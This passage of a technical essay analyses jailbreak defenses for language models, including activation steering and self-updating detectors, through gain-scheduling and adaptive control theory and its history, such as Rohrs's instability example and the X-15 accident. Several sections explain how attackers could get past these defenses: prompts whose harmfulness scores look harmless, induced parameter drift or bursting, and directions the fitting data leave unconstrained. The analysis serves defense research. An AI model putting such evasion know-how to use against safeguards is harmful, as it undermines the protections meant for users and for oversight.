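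Yu and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the detector had caught as few as ten jailbreaks. They also score the second half of each test sequence separately, to measure the defense after it has learned. A fixed rule would score the same in both halves, apart from chance. The detector also retrains during use on labels it produced, so a jailbreak it misses leads to no correction.

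*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a separate guard model that is fine-tuned when a prompt is far from its training data. An attack that resembles the training data triggers no update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies jailbreak detectors that are continuously retrained, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023.

| Design | Examples | Computed while the model runs | Changes after deployment | Relevant theory |
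|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed push | constant steering, PID steering | nothing | nothing | open-loop control |
| Fixed rule | CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer, ASTRA, activation capping, A-LQR | the strength of the push | nothing | gain scheduling, nonlinear state feedback |
| Self-updating defense | TIM, AdaptiveGuard | detection, then retraining | weights of the detector, the guard or the model | adaptive control, by analogy |

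### What gain-scheduling theory guarantees

Gain scheduling is standard in aircraft, which respond differently to their control surfaces at different speeds and altitudes. Engineers choose several operating points, design a linear controller for each, and interpolate between them using a scheduling variable such as the Mach number. As a rule of thumb, this variable should vary slowly and capture the plant's nonlinearity, so that the plant behaves almost linearly for any given value of the variable.

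A controller that works well at every fixed operating point can still be unstable when the operating point changes. *Gain Scheduling*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, reproduces an example that behaves like a weakly damped spring with a stiffness of 1 + 0.5θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1. The controller adjusts to θ and works equally well for every constant value. But if θ varies as cos(2t), the system becomes unstable because the stiffness goes through two cycles for each natural oscillation of the spring, much as a person standing on a swing drives it higher by bending and straightening twice per swing.

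Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, turned the two rules of thumb into theorems, and they published an analysis of the same two cases in *Analysis of gain scheduled control for nonlinear plants* (1990). In one case, the controller schedules on a reference trajectory, a path planned in advance. In the other, it schedules on the plant's own output y. For output scheduling, the theorem says roughly that errors stay bounded if four conditions hold:

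- The controlled system is stable, with some margin, at every constant value of y.
- The system's linearized dynamics, including the controller, change with y at a limited rate, without jumps.
- The output y itself changes slowly enough.
- The initial error and the incoming commands are small enough.

How small the errors and commands must be depends partly on how well y captures the nonlinearity. Shamma and Athans assume that whatever the linear model leaves out is at most k|v|², where v consists of the controller's internal state and the plant's deviation from its operating point. If the plant is linear in everything except y, k is zero and this restriction disappears. As k grows, the guarantee covers only smaller errors and commands.

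The theorem for planned trajectories also requires that the trajectory not excite unmodeled dynamics, which are behavior that the design model leaves out. Shamma and Athans doubt that any control strategy could compensate for such excitation, because the planned input goes directly to the plant.

According to Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, engineers often cite these guarantees to justify a design but rarely work out how slow the variation has to be. Leith and Leithead also criticize the 1990 theorem for output scheduling because it requires the state to stay near the origin. Since y is part of the state, it must stay near the origin too, so in general the theorem does not cover the wide range of operating points for which engineers use schedules.

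θ does not always have to change slowly. In *Gain Scheduling* (1992), Shamma and Athans called the practice of the time "necessarily limited to slow variations" but proposed a reformulation that could remove the limit. By 2000, when Rugh and Shamma's survey *Research on gain scheduling* appeared, linear parameter-varying methods had become a main line of research. From the start of the design, these methods treat θ as changing over time. One result, which Bernhardsson and Åström credit to Apkarian and Gahinet, guarantees stability for every θ(t) within a given bound, however fast it changes. But the designer must know how θ affects the plant, and the controller must receive the true value of θ.

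### A harmfulness score as the scheduling variable

Whether a harmfulness score varies slowly depends on the defense. CAST and AdaSteer keep it constant for the whole answer, while the other defenses recompute it at every token or steered layer. Between messages, an attacker can move any of these scores as far as rewording allows. In Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer's λ_r goes from its lowest value to its highest when the score changes by 7 units, and the average scores for different kinds of prompt span nearly 50 units.

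A switch like CAST's also breaks the condition that the dynamics change without jumps. Leith and Leithead leave switched systems out of their survey because such systems have a large literature of their own. A developer could make the dynamics change slowly by averaging the score over many tokens or limiting how fast λ can change, but the defense would then react late when a conversation turns harmful.

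The condition that the scheduling variable capture the nonlinearity is harder to meet. Physical laws connect an aircraft's airspeed and air density to the force on a control surface, but a steering defense relies on a correlation in the fitting data between the score and the model's response to a push. That correlation can fail even when no attacker knows about the defense. For example, AdaSteer's rejection push, used alone, made Gemma 2 9B stop fewer GCG attacks.

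Åström uses a similar problem to show the limits of constant-gain feedback. If a designer does not know whether a positive input will raise or lower the output, a fixed gain that works in one case will drive the output in the wrong direction in the other.

An attacker can deliberately search for exceptions to the correlation, which are harmful requests with harmless scores. The defense then fails the way an aircraft's controller does when the airspeed sensor ices up, where the schedule works as designed but selects the gains for the wrong speed. Theorems that allow the score to vary quickly do not help, because they assume it is measured correctly. A developer can therefore make the score vary slowly, but cannot ensure that it captures the nonlinearity when an attacker writes the input.

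Even if the score met both conditions, the theorems would not apply directly to steering. They describe plants that run in continuous time near equilibrium points, and a pass through a stack of layers has no such points, so the two rules of thumb apply to steering only by analogy.

### Stability over a fixed number of layers

Asymptotic stability means that small errors stay small and eventually shrink to zero. In a pass of 32 layers, an error can be on its way to zero and still be large at the end. Suppose an error has two components, p and q, and each layer changes them as follows:

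new p = 0.95p + q

new q = 0.95q

This system is asymptotically stable. Starting from p = 0 and q = 1, the value of p after k layers is k·0.95^(k−1), which tends to zero. However, p is about 6.5 after 32 layers and would not fall below 1 until the 89th. A system with a single error that grows by 1% at every layer is unstable, but after 32 layers the error is only 1.37 times its original size, so this system is the safer of the two for a model of that depth.

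A more useful property is bounded amplification, a numerical limit on how large an error can become by the last layer. If each layer multiplies the existing error by at most g and adds a new error of at most w, then after N layers

final error ≤ g^N·(initial error) + w(1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1))

With 32 layers, the sum in parentheses is 9.7 for g = 0.9, 32 for g = 1 and 201 for g = 1.1. Any finite stack with a finite g has some bound, so the size of the bound is what matters, as with input-to-state stability.

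This inequality is a theorem that applies directly to language models. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound for A-LQR with the same structure, adding up each layer's error multiplied by the amplification of the layers after it. A realistic g is hard to find because the worst case over all possible activations may be much larger than anything that occurs in practice.

### What to expect from a frozen rule

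A frozen rule should work on inputs close to the ones the developer fitted it on. If the model and the function λ(h) are continuous, activations that start close enough together get almost the same push and end close together, and the amplification bound limits how far apart they can end. This is a theorem, but it doesn't cover switches, which can treat two nearly identical inputs differently. Applying it to new jailbreaks of a familiar kind requires the empirical assumption that they produce activations near the old ones.

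A defense that sets steering strength from a score alone should fail where the score stops tracking danger. It must steer two inputs with the same score equally strongly, so a harmful request that scores like a typical harmless one gets the steering meant for harmless requests. This follows from the equations. Steering more strongly at that score would not solve the problem, because it would steer the harmless requests there just as strongly. Experiments are needed to determine how easily attackers can find such harmful requests.

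A defense with a frozen steering rule should not suffer from parameter drift, in which a self-adjusting controller's settings wander away from good values during operation. If attacks on it succeed more often over time, the attackers have improved or the mix of requests has changed. The exception is when a developer regularly refits the rule on recent traffic, because the defense and its developer then form a slow adaptive loop. If the rule is not refitted, a jailbreak that gets past it once will keep working about as often as before.

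## How self-adjusting controllers become unstable

A fixed steering rule can't adapt after a jailbreak gets past it. Letting the rule adjust its own strength while the model runs could address this, but it also allows the rule to drift. Control engineers began working on self-adjusting controllers for aircraft in the 1950s. By about 1980 they had proved that such controllers could be stable, but they soon found that the proofs relied on assumptions that real systems do not meet.

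### The ideal case

The self-adjusting controller from the Lund slides is an example of model-reference adaptive control. If the command is zero, the reference model's output can stay at zero, so the error is simply the plant's output y and only the feedback gain k matters. In the simplest version, the plant, the controller and the update law are

dy/dt = ay + u

u = −ky

dk/dt = y²

The designer does not know the constant a. If it is positive, the output grows by itself unless k exceeds a. The update law raises k for as long as there is any error, so k should eventually be large enough. The proof that it then stops rising works like the one in the slides, with a + 1 as a safe value for k:

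V = ½y² + ½(k − a − 1)²

dV/dt = y(a − k)y + (k − a − 1)y² = −y²

The terms containing k cancel because the update law is exactly y², so y and k stay bounded, as before. Since k rises by the accumulated total of y², that total must be finite, so y goes to zero. The controller does not use a, although the proof does.

With a = 0, the equations also imply that y² + k² stays constant. If the gain k starts at 0, it ends at 1 when y starts at 1 and at 25 when y starts at 25, so a single large error leaves the gain permanently high.

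The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The designer knows whether a positive input raises or lowers the output.
- Nothing disturbs the plant or its measurement.
- The plant responds to the input without any further delay or lag.
- The constant a does not change.

The textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* calls a similar list of assumptions the "ideal case". For larger plants, the third assumption becomes that the relative degree, which measures how directly the input acts on the output, is known. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all the stability proofs of the late 1970s needed this assumption.

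### Breaking the assumptions

Suppose the designer has the sign wrong, so that with a = 0 the plant is dy/dt = −u. The controller then increases every error, and each increase raises the gain. Starting from y = 1 and k = 0, the gain follows k = tan(t) and becomes infinite after 1.57 seconds. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, in 1983 Nussbaum disproved a conjecture that no controller could stabilize a plant without knowing this sign. However, a controller that works without knowing the sign has to try both directions, which makes some errors worse in the process.

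Now restore the right sign and add a constant disturbance d = 1:

dy/dt = u + d

u = −ky

dk/dt = y²

For any constant gain, the output would settle at 1/k. A gain of 5, for instance, would leave a harmless error of 0.2 forever. But the update law treats this leftover error as a reason to raise the gain. When k changes slowly, y stays close to 1/k, so

dk/dt ≈ 1/k², which gives k ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

The gain grows without limit, reaching about 3 after 9 seconds and 10 after 333 seconds, a behavior called parameter drift. It can't settle at any value K, because the output would then settle at 1/K and the update law would keep raising the gain at the rate 1/K².

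On this plant the drift does no visible harm, and the output even improves because 1/k keeps shrinking. The drift becomes harmful when another assumption fails. Suppose the controller acts through an actuator with two lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model because they are short. The loop is then stable only for gains below 20. At that gain, an oscillation of 10 radians per second sustains itself. The plant delays it by a quarter of a cycle and each lag delays it by an eighth, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction.

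The drifting gain k reaches 20 at about t = 2,700 seconds (45 minutes). By then the error has fallen to 0.05, so someone watching only the output would have seen only improvement. After that, the oscillation grows, the larger errors make the update law raise the gain further, and the loop cannot recover because k never falls. A smaller disturbance d only delays the instability. The gain takes about 2,700/d² seconds to reach 20, or roughly three days for d = 0.1.

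The lags can also cause instability without any disturbance. If y starts at 25, k passes 20 within about 0.03 seconds, before the actuator has responded much. So the controller with lags may be stable for small starting errors and unstable for large ones. In the early 1980s, Ioannou and Kokotovic proved that adaptive controllers with neglected dynamics can be stable from a limited region of starting conditions, and that the size of the region depends on how much faster the neglected dynamics are than the modeled ones. Rohrs and colleagues stress that even this limited result requires the neglected dynamics to be much faster.

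### Rohrs's example

Egardt published examples of instability in adaptive controllers in 1979, but the example that changed the field came from Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT. He and his colleagues first presented it in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) and published the journal version in 1985.

The designer in the example believes that the plant is

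dy/dt = −y + 2u

and wants it to behave like a reference model that responds three times as fast. The controller is u = k_r·r − K·y, where r is the command, and it adjusts both settings in the way the Lund slides describe. The ideal values are k_r = 1.5 and K = 1. In the real plant, the input first passes through another stage, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. This stage is heavily damped and about 15 times as fast as the plant, so leaving it out looks reasonable. Without it, every positive K would be stable. With it, a K above 17 produces growing oscillations at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

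Rohrs and colleagues started the simulations near the ideal settings, at k_r = 1.14 and K = 0.65.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin(8t) | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(8t) | K drifts, unstable within 560 seconds |
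| 0 | 3 | K drifts, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

They trace all the failures to one step in the update law, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and accumulates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a nonzero average:

average of sin(ωt)·sin(ωt + φ) = ½cos(φ)

The accumulated total then grows in proportion to time. Rohrs and colleagues prove that the ratio of the update mechanism's output to its input therefore has no upper limit. This is harmless in the ideal case because the rest of the loop never delays a wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. But at 16.1 radians per second, the neglected stage raises the delay to half a cycle, so the correction adds to the error.

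At 8 radians per second the delay is shorter, and the failure looks like the drift in the worked example: the output appears to settle into a small, steady oscillation while K slowly moves toward the unstable range. Rohrs and colleagues found this drift with a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency they tried. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output, which matches the 2,700/d² above.

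### How representative was it?

In a 1983 MIT report, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that a physical system under a self-adjusting controller "will eventually become unstable". In the milder journal version, they wrote that the algorithms are likely to produce unstable systems if engineers implement them directly as published, and recommended them only where a known stable controller can take over.

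The journal printed a reply by Karl Åström directly after the paper. Åström accepted the simulations but blamed the constant command, which cannot determine two settings. In Rohrs's plant, the output matches a constant command whenever k_r = K + 0.5, so the (k_r, K) pairs (1.5, 1) and (20.5, 20) match it equally well, and a small disturbance can push the settings from the first pair toward the second. A sufficiently large, slow sine wave as the command would determine both settings and stop the drift. The general condition is called persistent excitation. If the command is not informative enough, Åström suggests adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

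Åström's reply shows that the example does not rule out adaptive control in general. But the example is not artificial, because a constant command is one of the most ordinary kinds, and Rohrs and colleagues note that designers cannot choose their disturbances. The first simulation in the table is less representative because it needs a large sine wave at exactly the critical frequency, and the researchers chose its amplitude to make the instability appear in a reasonable time.

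Twenty years later, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) wrote that the example "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", but agreed that practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology. Anderson adds that, more generally, adaptive control can fail because a model estimated from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. In the worked example, a model that omits the plant's lags would fit data collected at a gain of 1 almost perfectly. That model predicts that a gain of 30 would work even better, but the real loop is unstable above 20. It would be safer to raise the gain in small steps and collect new data after each one.

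### The X-15 accident

Engineers met a version of this problem in flight well before the theory explained it. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had a self-adjusting controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Its designers therefore did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and during reentry, when flight conditions changed fastest, it damped the aircraft's motions earlier than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft.

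The method deliberately kept the gain near its limit, which left little margin for anything the designers had not allowed for, such as the maximum speed at which the actuators could move the control surfaces, about 26 degrees per second. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect. The gain changer therefore raised the gain past the stable range, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

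On November 15, 1967, an experiment on the right wing of an X-15 began to arc about a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin just under three minutes after the arcing began. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96, its adaptive flight control system, began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, this was the only fatal accident of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

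In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spin, and the controller began to oscillate. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that was built on a schedule of fixed gains and had a stability proof that accounted for actuator limits. With this controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the flight.

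Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion goes well beyond the one fault they simulated. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, they assumed the 80% figure, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin as the real one did. The MH-96 was also only part of the cause. Barshi and colleagues think that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first signs of malfunction, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They agree that this oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft.

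NASA took a more cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control, and an adaptive part raises the response when the error is excessive and lowers it when it detects oscillation at unwanted frequencies (NASA, 2015). Engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

### Four repairs

In the 1980s, engineers developed several changes to the update law, four of which became standard. The worked example with two lags shows what each of the four does.

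A dead zone stops the updates when the error is small. If k changes only while |y| is above 0.1, then with d = 1 the gain stops at 10, where the error is 0.1. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance can be, because with d = 3 the error would not fall to 0.1 until k reached 30, and the loop becomes unstable at 20. The controller also leaves any error smaller than the threshold uncorrected, even one it could have removed.

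Leakage, which Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed, pulls the gain steadily back toward zero:

dk/dt = y² − σk

With σ = 0.001 and d = 1, the gain settles at 10, where the two terms balance. On a plant without neglected dynamics, leakage keeps the gain bounded for a disturbance of any size, but the bound grows with the disturbance. With d = 3, the balance point is 20.8, slightly too high for stability with the lags. Leakage also keeps the error from reaching zero in the ideal case. If a = 1 and there is no disturbance, the gain falls to 1 and the error settles at about 0.03. Under some conditions, leakage can also cause bursting, in which long quiet periods end in sudden oscillations.

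Projection sets a hard limit on the gain. If the limit is 10, the gain stays at or below 10 regardless of the disturbance or the starting error. But the designer must know in advance a range that contains a good setting and excludes the dangerous ones. For example, a limit of 10 would make the controller useless on a plant with a = 12.

Normalization divides the update by a measure of signal size:

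dk/dt = y²/(1 + y²)

With normalization, the gain can rise by at most 1 per second, however large the error. On the plant without lags, a starting error of 25 leaves the gain at 2.5 instead of 25. But when errors are small, the denominator is close to 1, so normalization does almost nothing to prevent slow drift. With d = 1, the gain still reaches 20 at about t = 2,700. Normalization also slows the response to large errors, which may be the urgent ones.

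The following table gives the gain that each rule leads to when k starts at 0. The loop with lags is stable only for gains below 20.

| Update law | d = 1 | d = 3 | Starting error of 25, no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no limit | no limit | above 20 |
| Dead zone, threshold 0.1 | 10 | above 20 | above 20 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | 10 | above 20 | above 20 |
| Projection, limit 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
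| Normalization | no limit | no limit | about 2.5 |

Only projection passes all three tests, and theorists have proved more general results for it. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) shows that projection keeps the controller of a plant like Rohrs's bounded for any command and any starting point. The result holds for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes Rohrs's own. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection for linear plants with several states, provided the controller can measure all of them.

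Guarantees tend to be weaker for wider classes of plants. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point once the analysis includes neglected dynamics and limits on the input. Cusumano and Poolla solved a general version of the problem in 1988, but according to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), their bound on how much the loop amplifies disturbances grows so fast with the designer's uncertainty that it ensures only negligible robustness.

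A recent theorem concerns plants that engineers model with neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability if the neglected part of the plant, at each step, is at most

δ(1 + |past outputs| + |past inputs|)

for a small enough δ. One might expect a larger network to help, since it leaves less of the plant unmodeled. But a larger network can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers the δ that the theorem allows. How these effects balance is still an open question. A steering defense that maintained a learned model of the language model and updated it during use would face the same trade-off.

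### Two predictions for steering

The first prediction is that raising the gain of a feedback defense makes it less tolerant of effects its design leaves out. Suppose a defense is designed to remove a fraction g (its gain) of the measured error at each step, but a push has m times the effect the developer expected. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − gm, so the error shrinks only if gm is between 0 and 2. The defense therefore tolerates pushes up to 4 times as effective as expected when g = 0.5, but only up to 1.33 times when g = 1.5. Delays between a push and its measured effect would lower these limits further.

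This arithmetic is a theorem about such loops, but only experiments can measure how far m strays from 1 in a language model, because that depends on structure that a linear design neglects. The prediction fits A-LQR and the live PID controller of Skifstad and colleagues best, because both push toward a target from either side. Activation capping pushes only upward, so it can overshoot but will not push back down. CAST and AdaSteer are feedforward, so too much strength can damage their output, but they have no feedback loop to become unstable. If a feedback defense is becoming unstable, its results should improve as the gain rises and then deteriorate quickly, with corrections that alternate in direction. If the text only gets steadily worse, the push is probably just too large.

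The second prediction is that any defense that updates itself during use needs bounded updates. For example, a version of activation capping could raise its own strength whenever it still detects activations below the floor. With the English floor that Yoo and colleagues examined, a harmless conversation in Swahili would act like the constant disturbance d, and the strength would rise for as long as the conversation continued. As in Rohrs's simulations, the measured shortfall might shrink during this time. The damage would appear in something the defense does not measure, such as refusals of harmless requests or text quality. An attacker could also create the disturbance on purpose.

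The worked example suggests which bounds a self-updating steering rule would need, although this is only a prediction by analogy. A cap on total strength stops slow drift, and a limit on the change from any one conversation prevents an extreme input from using up the whole range at once. The threshold for updating should be larger than the shortfalls that occur in ordinary traffic, in every language the model supports.

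The cap has the same drawback as projection. A version of AdaSteer that refitted its line on live traffic could keep its current limits on the rejection strength. But if stopping a new jailbreak required a strength above the upper limit, that jailbreak would keep working no matter how many examples the defense had learned from.

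## Inputs and data chosen by an adversary

More examples improve a self-updating defense only if they vary in the right ways. Karl Åström made this point about Rohrs's simulations, where a constant command gave too little information to determine two controller settings. The input lacks variety by accident in most textbook examples, but an attacker can cause this deliberately and then add whatever small disturbance does the most damage.

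### Persistent excitation

Suppose a controller has to learn the parameters θ of a plant whose output is y = θ·w, where w is a list of measured signals called the regressor. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a time T and a number δ > 0 such that, for every starting time t and every direction q of length 1,

∫ (q·w(s))² ds ≥ δ, integrating from s = t to s = t + T

If every window of length T contains at least a fixed amount of activity in every direction, and there is no noise, standard estimators find the true parameters.

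With two parameters, the output is y = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂. Suppose the true values are (2, 0) and w₁ always equals w₂. The output is then (θ₁ + θ₂)w₁, so any two parameters that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. The integral is zero in the direction (1, −1), so the data do not determine θ₁ − θ₂. An estimator that starts at (0, 0) and uses gradient descent on the error stops at (1, 1), because each correction is parallel to w and therefore changes both parameters equally. It predicts the output perfectly on these inputs, but on the input (1, −1) it predicts 0 when the output is 2.

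The condition applies to the regressor, which in model-reference control includes the plant's output. A designer can vary the command, but the output also depends on the controller's changing settings. A varied regressor ensures that errors shrink exponentially from every starting point. According to *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015), engineers often wrongly conclude that a varied command is enough to ensure this.

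### Bursting

A little variation in the missing direction can be worse than none, because a small disturbance can mask it. In the same example, an input that alternates between (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01) is persistently exciting, but only barely. The true outputs are 2.02 and 1.98. If an adversary subtracts 0.04 from the first and adds 0.04 to the second, the outputs exactly match those of a plant with parameters (0, 2), so the estimator eventually settles on those parameters. It then predicts −2 instead of 2 for the input (1, −1), an error 100 times the size of the disturbance. If the adversary makes both the variation and the disturbance ten times smaller, the final error is still 4, although the attack takes longer to prepare.

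Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves this for a broad class of estimators, roughly those that adapt at a finite speed and find the true parameters whenever the input is persistently exciting and free of noise. However small the permitted disturbance, an adversary who also controls the input can make the error return again and again to

(largest input) × (distance from the true parameters to the farthest allowed setting) + (largest disturbance)

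Only the last term shrinks with the disturbance. The theorem does not apply to an estimator that gives up exact convergence, such as one with a dead zone. But a dead zone no longer helps if the plant's parameters also change slowly, because they can change while the input is too weak to reveal the change. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to such changes.

The result is bursting, in which long quiet periods are interrupted by sudden large errors. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can behave this way, and suggested preventing it with inputs that contain many frequencies. In a control loop, the settings can drift in a direction that the input does not excite until the loop becomes unstable. The growing signals are highly informative, so the controller quickly relearns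 good settings, the loop stabilizes, and the drift begins again.

Tsakalis simulated a loop in which the adversary drives this cycle. The plant is dy/dt = u + d and the controller is u = θ₁r + θ₂y, where r is the command and the ideal settings (θ₁, θ₂) are (1, −1). For 85 time units, the command is weak and the disturbance is d = −5y, never larger than 0.5. The disturbance acts like extra feedback, and the controller compensates by moving its settings toward (1, 4), which give exactly the desired behavior while the disturbance lasts. Then the disturbance stops and the command jumps to 1. The controller now adds 4y where the ideal settings would add −y, and the output would double every 0.17 time units if the settings stayed there. The controller recovers, but the bursts return in every cycle.

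This controller used projection, the repair that did best in the earlier worked example. It kept θ₂ between −4 and 4, a range that includes unstable settings. Tsakalis got the best results by using the data to rule out settings during operation, which shrank the allowed range. Bursts after the first were small. The method needs a reliable bound on the disturbance and a plant that does not change.

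### Guarantees against a worst-case opponent

Some controllers come with guarantees that hold even if an adversary chooses the disturbances. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, treats control as a game. The plant is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u the control input and w now stands for the disturbance. The adversary picks the matrices A and B from a finite list that the designer knows, and also picks every disturbance. The controller keeps a running total of each model's squared prediction errors, and at each step it uses the feedback gain designed for the model with the smallest total. If the plant starts at rest and certain matrix inequalities have a solution, then

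total squared error ≤ γ² × (total squared disturbance)

where the error combines the state and the control input, suitably weighted. The bound covers the learning period as well as what follows.

In Rantzer's example, the designer does not know whether a positive input pushes the plant up or down. No fixed linear controller can stabilize both versions, but the adaptive controller does, with γ = 19. It also tolerates neglected dynamics whose gain is below 1/19.

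A simpler plant shows what an adversary can do within such a bound. Let x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) ± u(t) + w(t), with the sign unknown. The adversary cancels the effect of each input u(t) with an equal and opposite disturbance w(t). The state then grows by 10% per step, and the controller learns nothing about the sign because the data fit both signs equally well. But the adversary has to match every input, and the inputs grow with the state, so the error and the disturbance grow together and their ratio stays bounded. The worst disturbance in Rantzer's example also grows exponentially to keep the controller uncertain about the sign.

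Rantzer also simulated a plant whose sign flips after ten steps. The controller took longer to learn the new sign than the original one, because the old data still supported the old model. An adversary could exploit this delay by behaving well for a while before attacking.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows a continuous range of possible vectors B, rather than a finite list, for plants with one control input and a known matrix A. When the data are insufficient, the controller provides the excitation it needs to learn by adding a random component to its input. In one simulation, it does nothing for three steps because the state is in a region where learning is not worthwhile. It then randomizes its input for one step and quickly learns B. The bound, with γ = 10 in this example, applies to the expected error.

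In *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2019) measure a controller's performance by its regret, which is its total cost minus that of the best fixed linear controller chosen with full knowledge of the plant and every disturbance. Their controller's regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on average regret per step therefore falls as T^(−1/3), or by a factor of 10 when T rises from a thousand to a million.

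For the first part of the run, also about T^(2/3) steps, the controller adds random pushes of +1 or −1 to the output of a stabilizing controller that the designer already has. It estimates A and B from the correlation between these pushes and later states. Ordinary least squares could give wrong estimates because an adversary's disturbances need not average to zero. The random pushes avoid this problem because the adversary has fixed the disturbances in advance, so the disturbances cannot be correlated with the pushes. This assumption fails if an attacker reads each reply before writing the next message.

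Low regret also does not guarantee good performance, because regret is measured relative to the best linear controller. If every linear controller does badly against a given sequence of disturbances, a controller can do equally badly and have no regret.

### The price of not knowing the plant

In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) drop the assumption that the designer already has a stabilizing controller. Their algorithm still works, but its start-up loss grows exponentially with the size of the system. They also prove that every algorithm, including randomized ones, has exponential loss in the worst case, even without disturbances.

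The proof uses a plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a large random matrix. A controller that knew A could bring the state to zero in one step by setting u = −Ax, but one that does not know A learns at each step only how A acts on the few directions it has tried so far. The state keeps acquiring random components in other directions, and with high probability their squared size at least doubles at every step. In d dimensions, the squared size reaches at least 2^(d/8 − 1) after d/8 steps. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, this bound has 154 digits.

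Chen and Hazan assume a single uninterrupted run with no resets or simulation. The developer of a steering defense does not face this problem, because they have the model's weights and can rerun any prompt as often as necessary. The bound is a reason for caution about defenses that would learn a model's response to steering from live traffic alone.

| Result | What the adversary chooses | What the designer must know | Guarantee |
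|---|---|---|---|
| Rantzer, finite list | one model from the list and disturbances of any size | the list | total squared error at most γ² times total squared disturbance |
| Rantzer, continuous range | B within a range and disturbances of any size | A and the range of B | the same bound, for the expected error |
| Hazan and colleagues | bounded disturbances, fixed in advance | a stabilizing controller | regret proportional to T^(2/3) |
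| Chen and Hazan | bounded disturbances | limits on the system's size and on how hard it is to control | similar long-run regret, plus an exponential start-up cost |

None of these theorems applies directly to steering, since they assume a linear plant with constant parameters. Rantzer's bounds also limit the error only relative to the disturbance, so they restrain an adversary who has difficulty producing large disturbances. In steering, the disturbance is a movement of the activations, which the attacker causes by changing the prompt. If an easy rewording moves the activations a long way, the bounds permit a large error. To get a useful number from them, a developer would need a limit on how far any prompt can move the activations.

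Exploration would also be awkward in a safety defense, because finding the necessary steering strength would require varying it on real requests. The most informative experiment might be to use weaker steering on a suspected jailbreak, which is also the most dangerous experiment.

### Fitting data as excitation

A steering defense with a fixed rule learns only before deployment, so its fitting data take the role that the input has in persistent excitation. The corresponding condition is that the activations in those data vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. In any direction where they do not vary, the fitting method, not the data, determines the rule's response.

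AdaSteer, for instance, computes its directions for Llama 3.1 8B from 45 prompts, whose activations span at most 45 of the 4,096 dimensions. Its scores are projections onto differences between averages of these activations, so they ignore any movement in the remaining 4,051 dimensions, even though the data contain no evidence that such movement is harmless.

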